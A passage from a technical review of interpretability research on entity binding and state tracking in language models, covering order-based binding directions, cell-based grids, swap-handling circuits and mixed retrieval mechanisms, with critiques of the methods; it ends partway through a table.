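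Three changes to the texts make it unlikely that the label records token position (such as "about ten tokens in") rather than order of mention. Adding filler such as "I will find out that" at the start moves every box to a later token, but the length of the filler had almost no correlation with the boxes' position along the direction. Repeating a fixed statement (for example, "the PC is in Box Z") let the researchers compare boxes at the same token position but at different places in the order, and the boxes still lined up by order. Finally, they inserted a long run of "ah, ah" after the first pair. One step along the direction still made the model answer with the second object, whereas a step to the second box's old token position would have led to an "ah".

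The researchers also tested whether the direction depends on binding. They replaced "the apple is in Box E" with sentences like "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E", which mention an object and a box without connecting them. The positions of objects and boxes along the direction remained strongly correlated, only slightly less than before. They conclude that the direction mainly encodes order. On this account, binding arises when the model compares the order numbers of an object and a box, which can match even if the two don't belong together.

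The single direction also depends on each box having one object. In a shorter 2025 version of the study, one box held three objects, mentioned first, third and sixth. Predicting all three positions in the order of mention from the box's activation took more than 20 components.

### A grid of entities and relations

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts from five domains in which every entity has several attributes. In one domain, a typical text describes three products and gives four countries for each: where it is made, where it was designed, where it is exported and where it is banned. The other domains cover cities, jobs, objects and family or work relationships. For each domain, the researchers filled in 1,000 tables at random and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one as a short story.

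Each attribute has two indices. The entity index is its entity's place in the order the text introduces entities, and the relation index is its relation's place in the order of relations. Export country is the third relation, so the third product's export country is in cell (3,3). Three entities and four relations make twelve cells.

The researchers then took the activation at each attribute token in Llama3-8B-Instruct, mostly at layer 15 of 32, and fitted a partial least squares regression. This method finds the directions along which the activations covary most with the labels, in this case the two indices, whereas principal component analysis ignores labels. Two to five components were enough for a nearly perfect fit, and layers 10 to 20 gave the best results. The attributes form a rough grid when plotted on the first two components, with entities separated along one direction and relations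 along another. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. Dai and colleagues call this format a Cell-based Binding Representation.

They propose that the model answers a question by working out which cell it needs and then finding the attribute there. To test this, they asked questions that don't name the relation. Suppose that, in a text, the table was made in Australia and the brush was made in China but designed in France. The question is, in effect, "the table is to Australia as the brush is to what?" Australia indicates relation 1 (country of manufacture) and the brush is entity 2, so the model should look in cell (2,1) and answer "China".

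Changing the cell should have different effects depending on whether the experimenter edits the question or the text. If the edit moves the relation index of "Australia" in the question from 1 to 2, the model should look in cell (2,2) and answer "France". If the experimenter leaves the question alone and moves "China" in the text from (2,1) to (2,2), nothing remains at the old address and two countries share the new one:

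| Edit to the text | Answer for manufacture, cell (2,1) | Answer for design, cell (2,2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | China | France |
| China moves to (2,2) | no match, so a guess | China or France |
| China and France change places | France | China |

Dai and colleagues edited the question by adding the average difference between neighbouring indices to its attribute, its entity, or the last token. In all five domains and both models, each edit lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the expected answer. They searched for the best edit strength between 0.4 and 1.6, and they measured logits, which can shift a good deal without changing the answer.

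They also mapped the plane. They chose 10,000 points in it and edited the activations of attributes in 50 texts according to each point. On the resulting map, each region belongs to one cell, and the attribute of that cell has the highest logit there. It is tempting to conclude that pushing "China" into France's region makes the model say "France", but that isn't what they measured. When they edited the activation of "China", they recorded the logit of "China" as the answer to its own question. That logit is highest when the chosen point is where "China" already was, since the formula then changes nothing, and it falls as the point moves away. If twelve attributes start from a grid and each one's logit falls with distance, assigning every point to the highest logit produces a map with cells. (The published setting for α in this experiment is −0.4, which by the printed formula moves an activation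 away from the chosen point. The peak would be in the same place either way.)

The map does show that displacement in this plane hurts retrieval, and so does a separate experiment. Perturbing the attributes within the subspace lowered accuracy sharply, while perturbing them along random directions had little or no effect. But this control is weak, because a random plane in a space of 4,096 dimensions barely overlaps with anything the model uses. A better control would use directions along which the activations vary just as much but which don't predict the indices.

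### How much of the grid comes from the regression

The regression looks for directions that match the integers 1, 2, 3 and 4, so it will show a grid whenever the data allow one. A small example proves that it could show a grid even when the model has none.

Partial least squares can find a perfect grid even in a model that stores twelve unrelated tags. Suppose the model gave each cell its own vector v(e,r) of length one, at right angles to the other eleven. Every cell would be equally far from every other, so the vectors would have no grid structure. But adding up all twelve vectors, each multiplied by e − 2, gives a direction whose dot product with any cell's vector is exactly e − 2, which places entities 1, 2 and 3 at −1, 0 and 1. Multiplying by r − 2.5 instead gives a second direction, which places the relations at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Partial least squares finds the plane that these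 two directions span, so it fits the grid perfectly with two components.

Dai and colleagues compared their fit with a fit to random indices. This comparison rules out a regression flexible enough to fit anything, but it rules out twelve unrelated tags only if every token in a cell receives the same wrong index. In that case, unrelated tags would fit the scrambled grid as well as the true one, while a real grid structure would fit the true one better.

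They also replaced 1, 2, 3, 4 with stretched sequences such as 1, 3, 9, 27 and 1, 5, 30, 100. The regression predicted these almost as well, and they conclude that the activations preserve order without fixed distances. But a regression on the twelve tags would also predict these sequences, because the construction above works for any numbers. An evenly spaced line would do worse, since it can account for at most 82% of the variance in 1, 5, 30, 100. Every sequence they tried was increasing, and an order such as 3, 1, 4, 2 would have been more informative.

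Decoding new texts can distinguish a grid from twelve unrelated tags only if the texts contain cells that the regression has not seen, because fixed tags would also transfer to new names and countries. The best evidence comes from 13 text patterns that each leave out some of the cells. Pattern 6, for example, has no attribute in cells (2,1) and (3,2), while pattern 5 has both. A regression trained on pattern 6 has to infer the positions of these two cells from the others, which is possible on a grid but not with unrelated tags. Dai and colleagues report that predictions transfer well between patterns, except for the three simplest. However, their scores combine cells seen in training with unseen ones, and four of the six cells in pattern 5 also occur in pattern 6.

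Transfer between domains adds less than it seems to. A regression trained on one domain predicted the indices in another with mixed success. The researchers then calculated a translation vector for each cell, the average activation in that cell in the first domain minus the average in the second. Adding the right vector to each activation from the second domain improved the predictions. But choosing the right vector requires knowing the cell, which is what the regression is supposed to find out. In symbols, an activation h from the second domain becomes

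h + (mean₁ − mean₂) = mean₁ + (h − mean₂)

where both means are for the cell that h belongs to. The sum is the first domain's average for the correct cell plus the individual deviation of h. The regression already maps that average to the right index, so the score would improve even if the two domains had nothing in common. Dai and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. For some pairs of domains, the translation vector alone predicted the index better than the activation did, and they suggest that it may contain index information. A single linear map learned for all cells, which doesn't need to know the cell in advance, did worse than the translation vectors.

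The unsupervised result for the boxes and the edits to the question don't have this circularity. They support an ordered code for entities in simple lists and a causal role for the indices. The evidence for the regular two-dimensional grid is weaker.

### Order or meaning on the relation axis

In the published samples, relations come in a fixed order within each domain. Manufacture is always first and design second, so "relation 2" could mean "the second relation introduced" or "design".

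Dai and colleagues tested whether the index follows word order. They kept the first entity's attributes in the usual order and shuffled those of the second and third. The grid remained, and regressions trained on the original texts predicted the indices in the shuffled ones with an R² of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The relation coordinate is therefore not just a left-to-right count of an entity's attributes. But the first entity still introduced the relations in the same order, so the coordinate could record either the order in which relations were first mentioned or the relations themselves. Distinguishing these possibilities would require some texts to introduce design before manufacture.

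The researchers themselves tested whether the subspace is semantic or merely positional, using texts in which some relations are close in meaning. In one, Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. In two other versions, the meaning changes after the first job or the third. The researchers projected the four jobs into the subspace fitted on the main texts and measured how similar their positions were. Jobs with similar relations formed blocks, and the boundary between blocks moved with the change in meaning. This pattern was much less clear in a random projection. They conclude that the subspace carries semantic information as well as indices.

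The conclusion seems reasonable because order alone would not move the boundary, though in the examples the boundary also coincides with a "yet" or a "but". The conclusion implies that the relation coordinate is not a pure order label and may not be an order label at all.

They also compared their method with the binding directions of Feng and colleagues on the gender bias texts. Their method identified the right person in 95% of stereotypical texts and 94% of the others, compared with about 93% and 83% for the earlier method. But in the example they print, the two genders come in the same order as the two occupations, so a model that matched them by order alone would also get the right answer.

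### Counting facts instead of names

Even for entities, "order" is ambiguous. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, distinguished the order of names from the order of facts in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Zhou recorded the activation at the last token of the question and calculated its average change when the question switches from one fact to another. Adding this average change, called the "ordinal vector", should make the model answer with the food from a specific other fact in lists of four facts with new names and foods. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched this prediction.

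| Vector added | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal vector, one name per fact | 84.1 | 53.9 | 36.2 |
| Two names in one fact, vector chosen by order of facts | 65.3 | 34.0 | 12.1 |
| Two names in one fact, vector chosen by order of names | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Person and relation changed together | 68.5 | 57.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum of the separate person and relation changes | 43.8 | 44.0 | 18.8 |

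Random vectors almost never worked in the first test. In all three models, the answers clearly matched the order of facts more than the order of names, although the effect in Llama was small. Zhou also lengthened some of the facts so that order and distance in tokens predicted different answers, and the models gave the answer predicted by order much more often.

The last two rows concern the grid. Here the texts state four facts about two people and two relations, such as "Alice eats the apple. Alice carries the pear." On a regular grid, the step from Alice to Bob plus the step from eating to carrying would equal the diagonal step, but the difference between the sum and the diagonal step was more than half as long as the diagonal step. This is unsurprising if the labels only record the facts' places in a list, because four places in a list need not form a parallelogram. Zhou predicted the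 direction of the difference from the order of the facts alone, with a cosine of 0.38 to 0.47, compared with −0.02 for shuffled orders.

Another of Zhou's tests contradicts the cell account more directly. Zhou rearranged the four facts in two ways, one of which still introduces Alice before Bob and eating before carrying. In that arrangement, used in about half of the texts, every fact keeps its entity and relation indices, so under the cell account an old vector that changes the person should still work. In Qwen it worked in only 9.0% of all cases, while a vector chosen by the new order of the facts worked in 69.7%. This result concerns the activation at the end of the question, so the attributes in the text could still lie on two axes, but the model would then have to find them without matching two separate indices.

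Some questions do have two nearly independent coordinates, one for the fact and one for the role being asked about. With a fact like "Alice loves Bob", a question can be about the person who loves or the person who is loved. In Qwen, adding a vector for the fact to a vector for the role explained 77% of the variation between questions, compared with 82% when every combination of fact and role had its own vector. The second coordinate here is a grammatical role, which does not depend on when a relation first appeared.

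Models also do not have to rely on order alone. *Mixing Mechanisms* describes retrieval as a mixture of a positional mechanism and two others, which it calls lexical and reflexive. This might help explain Llama's low scores, since replacing the last-token activation with the model's own activation for the designated question succeeded in 91.9% of cases, compared with 36.2% for the ordinal vector.

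## How models answer after a binding has been changed

Unlike the texts discussed so far, some texts change a binding after stating it. For example, the first three sentences of a text might put a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, and the fourth might give an instruction to swap the contents of R and S. If asked what Box R contains, a model should then answer "sock", although the text never directly states that the sock is in Box R. If models label pairs as the earlier experiments suggest, Box R and the rabbit share label 0, Box S and the sock share label 1, and Box T and the toy share label 2. After the swap, these labels would pair Boxes R and S with the wrong objects.

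### Two ways to handle a swap

The model could work out the new contents of every box when it reads the swap, store them, and later look up Box R. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, call this a global state update. A transformer can't go back and edit the activations at "rabbit" and "sock", because those depend only on tokens before the swap, so it would have to store the updated state separately, at the swap sentence or just after it.

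Under the alternative, retrieval conditioned rebinding, the original pairs stay as they are and the model keeps only a note of the swap. When the question names Box R, the model takes label 0, exchanges it for label 1 and looks for the object that carries label 1. For a swap of pairs i and j, the exchange is

ρ(i) = j, ρ(j) = i, and ρ(k) = k for every other pair

so the answer to a question about box k is the object with label ρ(k).

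Both procedures give "sock" for Box R, "rabbit" for Box S and "toy" for Box T, so the answers alone can't distinguish them, but interventions can. If the end of the swap sentence holds a complete new record, replacing that record with one from a text with different contents should change the answers about all the boxes. The word "sock" should also reach the answer through that record. Under rebinding at retrieval, "sock" should come directly from the second sentence, and the swap sentence should only specify which boxes trade places.

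An intermediate design is also possible, in which the model stores at the swap that Box R now goes with label 1 and Box S with label 0, but retrieves the objects only when asked. The model would then retrieve "sock" the same way as under rebinding at retrieval, and only the test at the swap sentence could distinguish the two designs.

### Pointer, address and payload

Oh and Demberg build on the account of retrieval in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025). In a typical story from that paper, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model must then answer what Carla believes the cup contains. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered about 95% of such questions correctly.

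In a lookback, the pointer and the address are copies of the same reference. The model places the address at an earlier token, next to a payload that may be useful later, and the pointer at the token that needs the payload. The coffee question takes two lookbacks:

1. The model gives each character, container and drink an order label. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second.
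2. It copies the labels of Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", where they form an address. The payload beside them is coffee's own label, "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the last token as a pointer.
4. The pointer matches the address, and attention brings "second drink" to the last token.
5. "Second drink" now serves as a pointer itself. It matches the same label at "coffee", and attention brings the word.

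The best evidence for this sequence is a patch that makes the model give an answer that is wrong for both stories. Prakash and colleagues paired the story above with one that introduces the characters and containers in the opposite order and uses new drinks. Its answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the activation at the final colon from the tea story into the coffee story, one layer at a time. Between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the first drink in the coffee story, so the copied activation must have encoded "first drink". A patch that only damaged the activation wouldn't consistently produce that word. After layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories, so by then the activation encoded the word itself.

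The researchers located the earlier steps in the same way. They took activations from a story with its sentences in the opposite order. Patching these in at the two drinks reversed the answer in layers 33 to 38. Patching the characters and containers reversed it in layers 20 to 34, but only when the researchers froze the activations at the drinks, because otherwise the pointer and the address changed together and still matched. This is good evidence that both are copies of the same reference. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, blocking attention to the entity named in the question, from the last token and from the token after the entity, reduced accuracy to 6%, which also fits a pointer that travels through the question.

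In some stories a later sentence changes the answer. If the text adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, his belief about the cup should change from "unknown" to "coffee". Patching the added sentence produced this change in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens produced it after layer 31. In the layers between, only both patches together worked. Prakash and colleagues infer a third lookback, whose pointer and address have to change together. They are less certain about its payload, because stories with two characters can't show exactly what the model retrieves.

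None of these stories overwrites a binding, since each container is filled once. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, came closer by giving one object two values, as when Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red. In 7-billion-parameter models from three families, they found one subspace that holds the colour and others, at the end of the question, that select Anna's colour or the real one. Swapping the selecting part between two texts switched the answer to the other colour in the same text, without importing a colour from the other text. The part that holds the colour seems not to encode whether that colour is believed or real, because a subspace fitted to one kind of question worked 89% to 95% as well on the other. Steele and colleagues think the selecting part may be a lookback pointer, but say that confirming this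 would require testing queries and keys.

### The route of the sock

Oh and Demberg studied the swap in four instruction-tuned models: Google's Gemma2-9B and Gemma3-12B, and Meta's Llama3.2-3B and Llama3.1-8B. First they traced the box in the question, the box it swaps with and the object in the answer. For the object, they took the activation at "sock" in one text, put it into a text with a cup in the same place, and checked whether the answer changed from "cup" to "sock". They repeated this for each token and layer, over 300 examples.

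Information about "sock" went directly from its original mention to the last token in the later layers, without passing through an updated representation of Box R. Information about the boxes had most of its effect after the swap sentence and moved through several tokens towards the end. Rebinding at retrieval predicts this pattern, but the pattern also fits the design that updates only the boxes' labels.

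Oh and Demberg tested whether the model stores the boxes' new contents after a swap by patching activations at the period after the swap instruction and asking about each of the three boxes. Only the answer about the box in the original question shifted noticeably. Patching at the colon after the question affected the answers about all the boxes more strongly and consistently. They conclude that the model has some information about the swap before it reads the question, but no complete record of the new contents.

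The weak effect at the period is better evidence than the strong effect at the colon, because every answer has to pass through the colon, the last token, under either hypothesis. But an updated state could be spread over several words of the swap sentence, and a patch at one token would miss most of it. The results were similar with five boxes and an additional distractor swap.

### Thirty-eight attention heads

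To find the components involved, Oh and Demberg used path patching, which changes what one attention head sends to another and leaves its other effects alone. They worked backwards from the answer and kept the heads whose replacement most reduced the probability of the correct object. They sorted these heads into five groups, listed here in the order in which information should pass through them:

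- Group E, the binding anchor, writes the box's identity at its first mention.
- Group D, the swap position transmitter, carries this information along the swap sentence.
- Group C, the position updater, attends to the box position that applies after the swap.
- Group B, the dereferencer, reads the resulting reference at the final colon.
- Group A, the answer retriever, attends to the object and increases its logit.

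The roles come from an earlier circuit for texts without swaps and serve as a guide to interpretation. Oh and Demberg chose the heads by measurement, then removed those that contributed less than 1%. In Gemma2-9B this left 38 of 672 heads: 11 in Group A, 17 in B, 9 in C, one in D and none in E. They suggest that Group E's information may already be in the residual stream, which pruning heads doesn't remove.

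With the outputs of all other heads replaced by their averages, these 38 heads chose the right object in 89% of cases. The full model was always right, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about chance for three objects. The circuit was much less decisive than the full model, however. Its average lead for the right object was 2.76 logits, compared with 8.87. The circuits in the other models were also small:

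| Model | Heads in the circuit | Circuit accuracy | Full model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 38 of 672 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma3-12B | 83 of 768 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

Oh and Demberg used another patch to test whether a group carries a pointer or the object itself. The second text in this test mentions Box S first, with an egg, and then Box R, with a tree. After the swap, Box R contains the egg, so the model has to retrieve the first object. They copied Group B's attention pattern at the final colon from this text into the original one, where the first object is the rabbit. The logit of "rabbit" rose by 6.79. In a control that kept the boxes in their original order and changed only the objects, the logit of the new object, "egg", rose by 0.26.

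The increase for "rabbit" is strong evidence that Group B's attention determines which object the model retrieves. The contrast with "egg" adds little, because a copied attention pattern contains only weights. The vectors it weights still come from the original text, which doesn't mention an egg, so the number for "egg" should be small. But in some of the other models, the same kind of patch to Group A increased the logit of "egg", which is odd because weights alone can't easily explain it.

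The patch also doesn't show where label 0 becomes label 1, because it changes the reference after the model has accounted for the swap. Group D, which should carry the swap information, has a single head in Gemma2-9B, and no experiment isolates the exchange of labels.

### The same algorithm with different traces

Copying an attention pattern sets which tokens the heads attend to, but doesn't explain why they attend to them. Oh and Demberg therefore tested whether Group B matches labels. They averaged the queries at the final colon over texts that require the same label, and did the same for the keys at the boxes and objects. They then subtracted one average from another to get a vector for changing one label into another, much as Feng and Steinhardt had done with whole activations.

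If the heads match labels, changing only the query or only the keys should redirect attention to the other pair. Changing both should have no net effect, because the new query again matches the original pair. The table gives the change in the logarithm of the ratio of attention on the other pair to attention on the original pair. A change of 2.66 multiplies that ratio by about 14.

| Labels changed | Gemma2-9B | Gemma3-12B | Llama3.2-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
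|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the query | 2.66 | 0.26 | −0.46 | 0.18 |
| In the keys | 2.08 | 0.29 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| In both | −0.12 | −0.04 | 1.69 | 0.98 |
| Random direction | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.10 | 0.17 |

Gemma2-9B behaves as predicted. In the Llama models, changing the keys redirects attention but changing the query doesn't, so the two changes don't cancel. Oh and Demberg describe this as a difference between model families, with labels visible in both queries and keys in Gemma and mainly in keys in Llama. However, the evidence for the Gemma pattern comes largely from Gemma2-9B, because the effects in Gemma3-12B are so small that there is little to cancel.

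The Llama pattern could also come from heads that don't match labels at all. Suppose the keys of two pairs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a head's query is (1, 0) whatever the question. The head always attends to the first pair. Exchanging the labels in the keys moves its attention to the second pair. The query edit does nothing, because the average difference between the head's queries is zero. Making both edits therefore has the same effect as changing the keys alone, which is close to the result for Llama3.1-8B. Such a preference averages out if the test texts require each pair equally often, so this explanation depends on how balanced they are. Oh and Demberg note that an effect may also be missing because the model represents the label nonlinearly or spreads it over several subspaces, where an average difference wouldn't capture it.

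So different traces don't necessarily mean different algorithms. A researcher who looked for the label only in queries would find it in Gemma2-9B and miss it in Llama3.1-8B, even if both models follow a pointer. But showing that they share an algorithm requires evidence that doesn't depend on where the label is visible. Copying attention patterns provides some, because it works regardless of which vectors produced the patterns. It indicated that Group B had a pointer role in every model except Llama3.2-3B. That model also answered only 71% of the questions correctly, although its query and key results were nearly the same on the questions it got right.

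### When the text adds and removes objects

Oh and Demberg cite a similar conclusion from *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The texts in that paper describe seven boxes, then objects being put in, removed or moved to another box. Tang, Zhao and colleagues mainly studied CodeLlama-13B, a version of Llama trained on code, and ran additional tests on Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B.

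One set of linear probes predicted which box held each object, and another predicted whether an object was in the box named in the question. At the last token of the question, the first set, which covered all seven boxes, was right for fewer than 30% of the objects mentioned, with chance at about 12%. The second set reached nearly 90%, with chance at 50%. Probes at the box names in the operation sentences also did badly. In CodeLlama, only 13% of the objects they predicted to be in a box were actually there.

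Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant information in parallel once it knows which box matters. If it instead went through the changes one by one in successive layers after reading the question, earlier states of the box should be readable in earlier layers than the final state, but they were not.

Their evidence against a complete stored state has a weakness. In the prompt format they used for the probes, CodeLlama gave the exact contents of a box in at most 23% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in at most 56%. A model that often gets the contents wrong may have no correct state to find. (The test across layers used only correctly answered examples.)

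The model handles adding and removing objects differently. When an object is put in a box, the model uses groups of attention heads much like those it uses for the original description, and the two circuits send order information through interchangeable subspaces. When an object is removed, the model puts a "removed" tag on the object's token, which later makes that object a less likely answer. Probes can read the tag at both the object and the box name, but the answer changes only when the tag is erased at the object. The model therefore seems to remove the object from every box at once.

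This mechanism works in ordinary test texts, where each object occurs in only one box. Tang and colleagues used it to predict failures in three new kinds of text, with 300 examples of each. The table gives the share of answers that wrongly omitted the object.

| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| "Remove the hat from Box 0", when the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| A pill is in two boxes and leaves one of them | 56% | 27% |
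| A peach leaves one box and then goes into another | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag in CodeLlama brought the object back in 66% of the failures of the first kind, 73% of the second and 24% of the third. Predicting mistakes that existing tests had not revealed is stronger evidence for an algorithm than decoding a tag. But the 1% for the larger model means that this model can't rely only on a permanent tag, because it apparently takes the order of the two operations into account.

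### Looking for step-by-step updating

A task made up entirely of rearrangements is the clearest place to look for a model that updates its state one action at a time. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small models, mostly Pythia-160M, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to output the new order after each rearrangement.

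They found no evidence of step-by-step updating. Some models combine neighbouring actions, then combine the results:

a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃)

Each layer can double the number of actions covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 actions. A procedure that handles one action per layer would need about 100 layers, but Pythia-160M has 12. Other models first compute whether the number of exchanges is even or odd, which rules out half the possible orders, and then use the same doubling procedure to identify the correct order among the rest.

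Li and colleagues distinguished these procedures by restoring the activations up to a given token, layer by layer, and by training probes. In the doubling procedure, the number of tokens whose activations must be restored to recover the answer doubles with each layer, as does the share of states that a probe can read. In a step-by-step procedure, both would grow linearly. Models that used only the doubling procedure generally performed better on longer sequences.

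These models don't update step by step, but they do compute the complete state after every action, which the box experiments did not find. A transformer can therefore learn to keep a global state up to date without going through the actions in order. Tang and colleagues suspect that the results differ because their texts name each object, so a model can retrieve it directly. Training may also matter, since Li and colleagues penalised every wrong intermediate state, whereas predicting ordinary text rarely requires a model to give the contents of every box after each sentence. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same procedures for situations described in natural language.

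The closest evidence for step-by-step tracking comes from models that write out their intermediate reasoning. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) found groups of late-layer neurons that identify the current state with nearly 100% accuracy. They interpret these as an implicit finite state automaton, a machine that moves from one state to the next with each input. Written steps make tracking easier because the model can read an earlier result from the text.

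A model that postpones updates until retrieval still has to handle several changes in the right order. Suppose Box R holds the rabbit and Box S the sock, and the text swaps the contents of R and S, then those of S and T. Box T now contains the rabbit. To find it, the model has to go from T back to S through the second swap, then from S to R through the first. Applying the swaps in the order of the text would lead from T to S and give "sock". Oh and Demberg didn't test such chains. Their extra swap was a distractor, and they list multiple swaps as future work.

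Longer chains remain difficult even for frontier models. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks tasks in four levels of difficulty. Variables keep their first value in the first level and can receive new values in the second. In the third, they receive values that depend on earlier ones, as in repeated swaps of three objects. The fourth is general state tracking, which includes repeated swaps of five objects. None of the pretrained models in the benchmark, open or closed, reliably solved the third level.

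## Retrieval when many entities are bound at once

Most of the contexts so far contain between two and seven pairs. With two pairs, each is either first or last, so a model could find the right one using only rough information about order. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger, ICLR 2026) used lists of up to 20 groups and tested three ways a model might find the answer.

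A group consists of two or three entities. In the boxes task, a group is an object and its box. In the music task, it is a performer, a genre and an instrument, and the question names two and asks for the third. Eight other tasks have the same three-part form, with subjects ranging from chemistry to Python dictionaries. The nine models come from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and have 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested all nine on boxes and music, and tested gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it on all ten tasks.

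### Three mechanisms and two texts that separate them

The researchers write each hypothesis as a small causal model, with a single stored variable that determines the answer:

- The positional mechanism stores the number of the group that the question is about. It returns the wanted entity from the group with that number.
- The lexical mechanism stores the word named in the question. It returns the wanted entity from the group that contains this word.
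- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself. It returns the answer if the pointer finds it in the text.

"Position" here means order of mention, for which Dai and colleagues found a direction in Llama2-7B. All three mechanisms give the same answer on an ordinary text, so the researchers used pairs of texts like this one, in which each group states what somebody loves.

| Text | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Question | Answer |
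|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Counterfactual | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They patched the residual stream at the last token from the counterfactual text into the original one. For each model they chose the last layer at which this token holds information about what to retrieve but not yet the retrieved word. The patch changes all three variables at once, and each change leads to a different word:

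- The group number changes from 4 to 2. The second group of the original text contains "jam".
- The word from the question changes from "Tim" to "Ann". In the original text, Ann loves ale.
- The pointer changes from "tea" to "pie". The word "pie" occurs in the original text, so the answer is "pie".

If the patch has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

### Why a model would point to the answer

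A pointer to the answer is useful because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose the text states that Tim loves tea and the question is "Who loves tea?" The lexical mechanism works only if the activation at "Tim" contains "tea", but it can't, because "tea" comes later in the text. The question "What does Tim love?" doesn't have this problem, because the activation at "tea" can contain "Tim".

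The reflexive mechanism avoids the obstacle in three steps. When the model reads "tea", it copies a pointer from "Tim" that leads back to "Tim". When the question mentions "tea", attention finds the earlier "tea" and retrieves the pointer. The pointer then moves to the last token, where attention follows it to "Tim" and retrieves the name.

Because attention only runs left to right, a model that answers by content needs some such detour. The detour doesn't have to use a pointer, since the model could store the name itself at "tea" and retrieve it from there. The model could also ignore content and match the group numbers at "Tim" and "tea".

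The patch described above can't show whether the copied activation contains a pointer or the finished answer, because the reflexive prediction, "pie", is also the answer to the counterfactual text. The researchers therefore changed the counterfactual so that its answer, for example "cod", doesn't occur in the original text. If the activation contained the finished answer, the model would still output "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to refer to. They ran this control on gemma-2-2b-it with questions whose answer comes first in its group, where the reflexive mechanism is strongest. When they patched the layer they had been using, the model didn't output the absent word. When they patched one layer later, it did, so the model can output a word that is missing from the text.

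Blocking attention gave further evidence that the reflexive mechanism has to retrieve its pointer from the text, while the lexical mechanism needs only the word in the question. When the researchers prevented the word in the question from attending to its earlier mention and the token after it in layers 8 to 12, accuracy on questions about the first entity fell to 6%. On questions about the second entity, accuracy stayed at 90% even when they blocked attention from the word in the question to every entity in the text at all layers.

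A pointer to "pie" must differ from a pointer to "jam", so the last token holds enough information to identify the answer before the model has retrieved it. A probe that reads "pie" from this layer would therefore not show that the model has already retrieved the word.

### Twenty groups

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determines nearly all of gemma-2-2b-it's answers when the patched number refers to the beginning or end of the list, but only about 20% when it refers to the middle. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms produce many of the other answers, and the rest match none of the three predictions. These unexplained answers become rarer with distance from the patched position, which suggests that the model represents position only approximately.

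Which of the other two mechanisms the model relies on more depends on the answer's place in its group. The model relies mostly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer comes first, mostly on the lexical one when it comes last, and on both when it comes in the middle. Left-to-right attention would lead us to expect this pattern.

The pattern was similar in all nine models and all ten tasks, and it remained when the researchers chose the wording of each group at random from 12 alternatives. Position was more effective in the larger Qwen models than in the smaller ones. It became less effective in the middle of the list as the list grew from 3 groups to 20. Overlap in the activations may explain this decline. Probes and principal component analysis separate the first and last groups easily, but the middle groups overlap, especially in longer lists.

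In *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, the slides for their conference talk, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger report that the models' accuracy stays above 98% as the number of groups increases.

The 20% is the share of answers that follow position when the patch makes the three mechanisms disagree, which they never do in an ordinary run. When the researchers instead made position agree with either the reflexive or the lexical mechanism, the model consistently gave the shared answer. Position may therefore contribute to far more than 20% of ordinary answers about the middle of a list.

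### The mixture as a formula

To describe how the mechanisms combine, the researchers assign each group i a score:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. N is a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on i_P, so the positional term also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. The other two terms are "one-hot", meaning each adds its weight to only one group. The width σ is a quadratic function of i_P/n, where n is the number of groups, so the curve can be narrow when i_P is near either end and wide when it is in the middle. Each group's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all the exponentials.

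In the patched text about Tim and his tea, for example, position indicates group 2, the lexical mechanism indicates group 1 and the reflexive mechanism indicates group 3. This example uses invented weights of w_pos = 5, w_lex = 2 and w_ref = 1. The table shows the calculation with a width of 1, then with a width of 0.5.

| Answer | Positional term, σ = 1 | Other terms | Score | Probability, σ = 1 | Probability, σ = 0.5 |
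|---|---|---|---|---|---|
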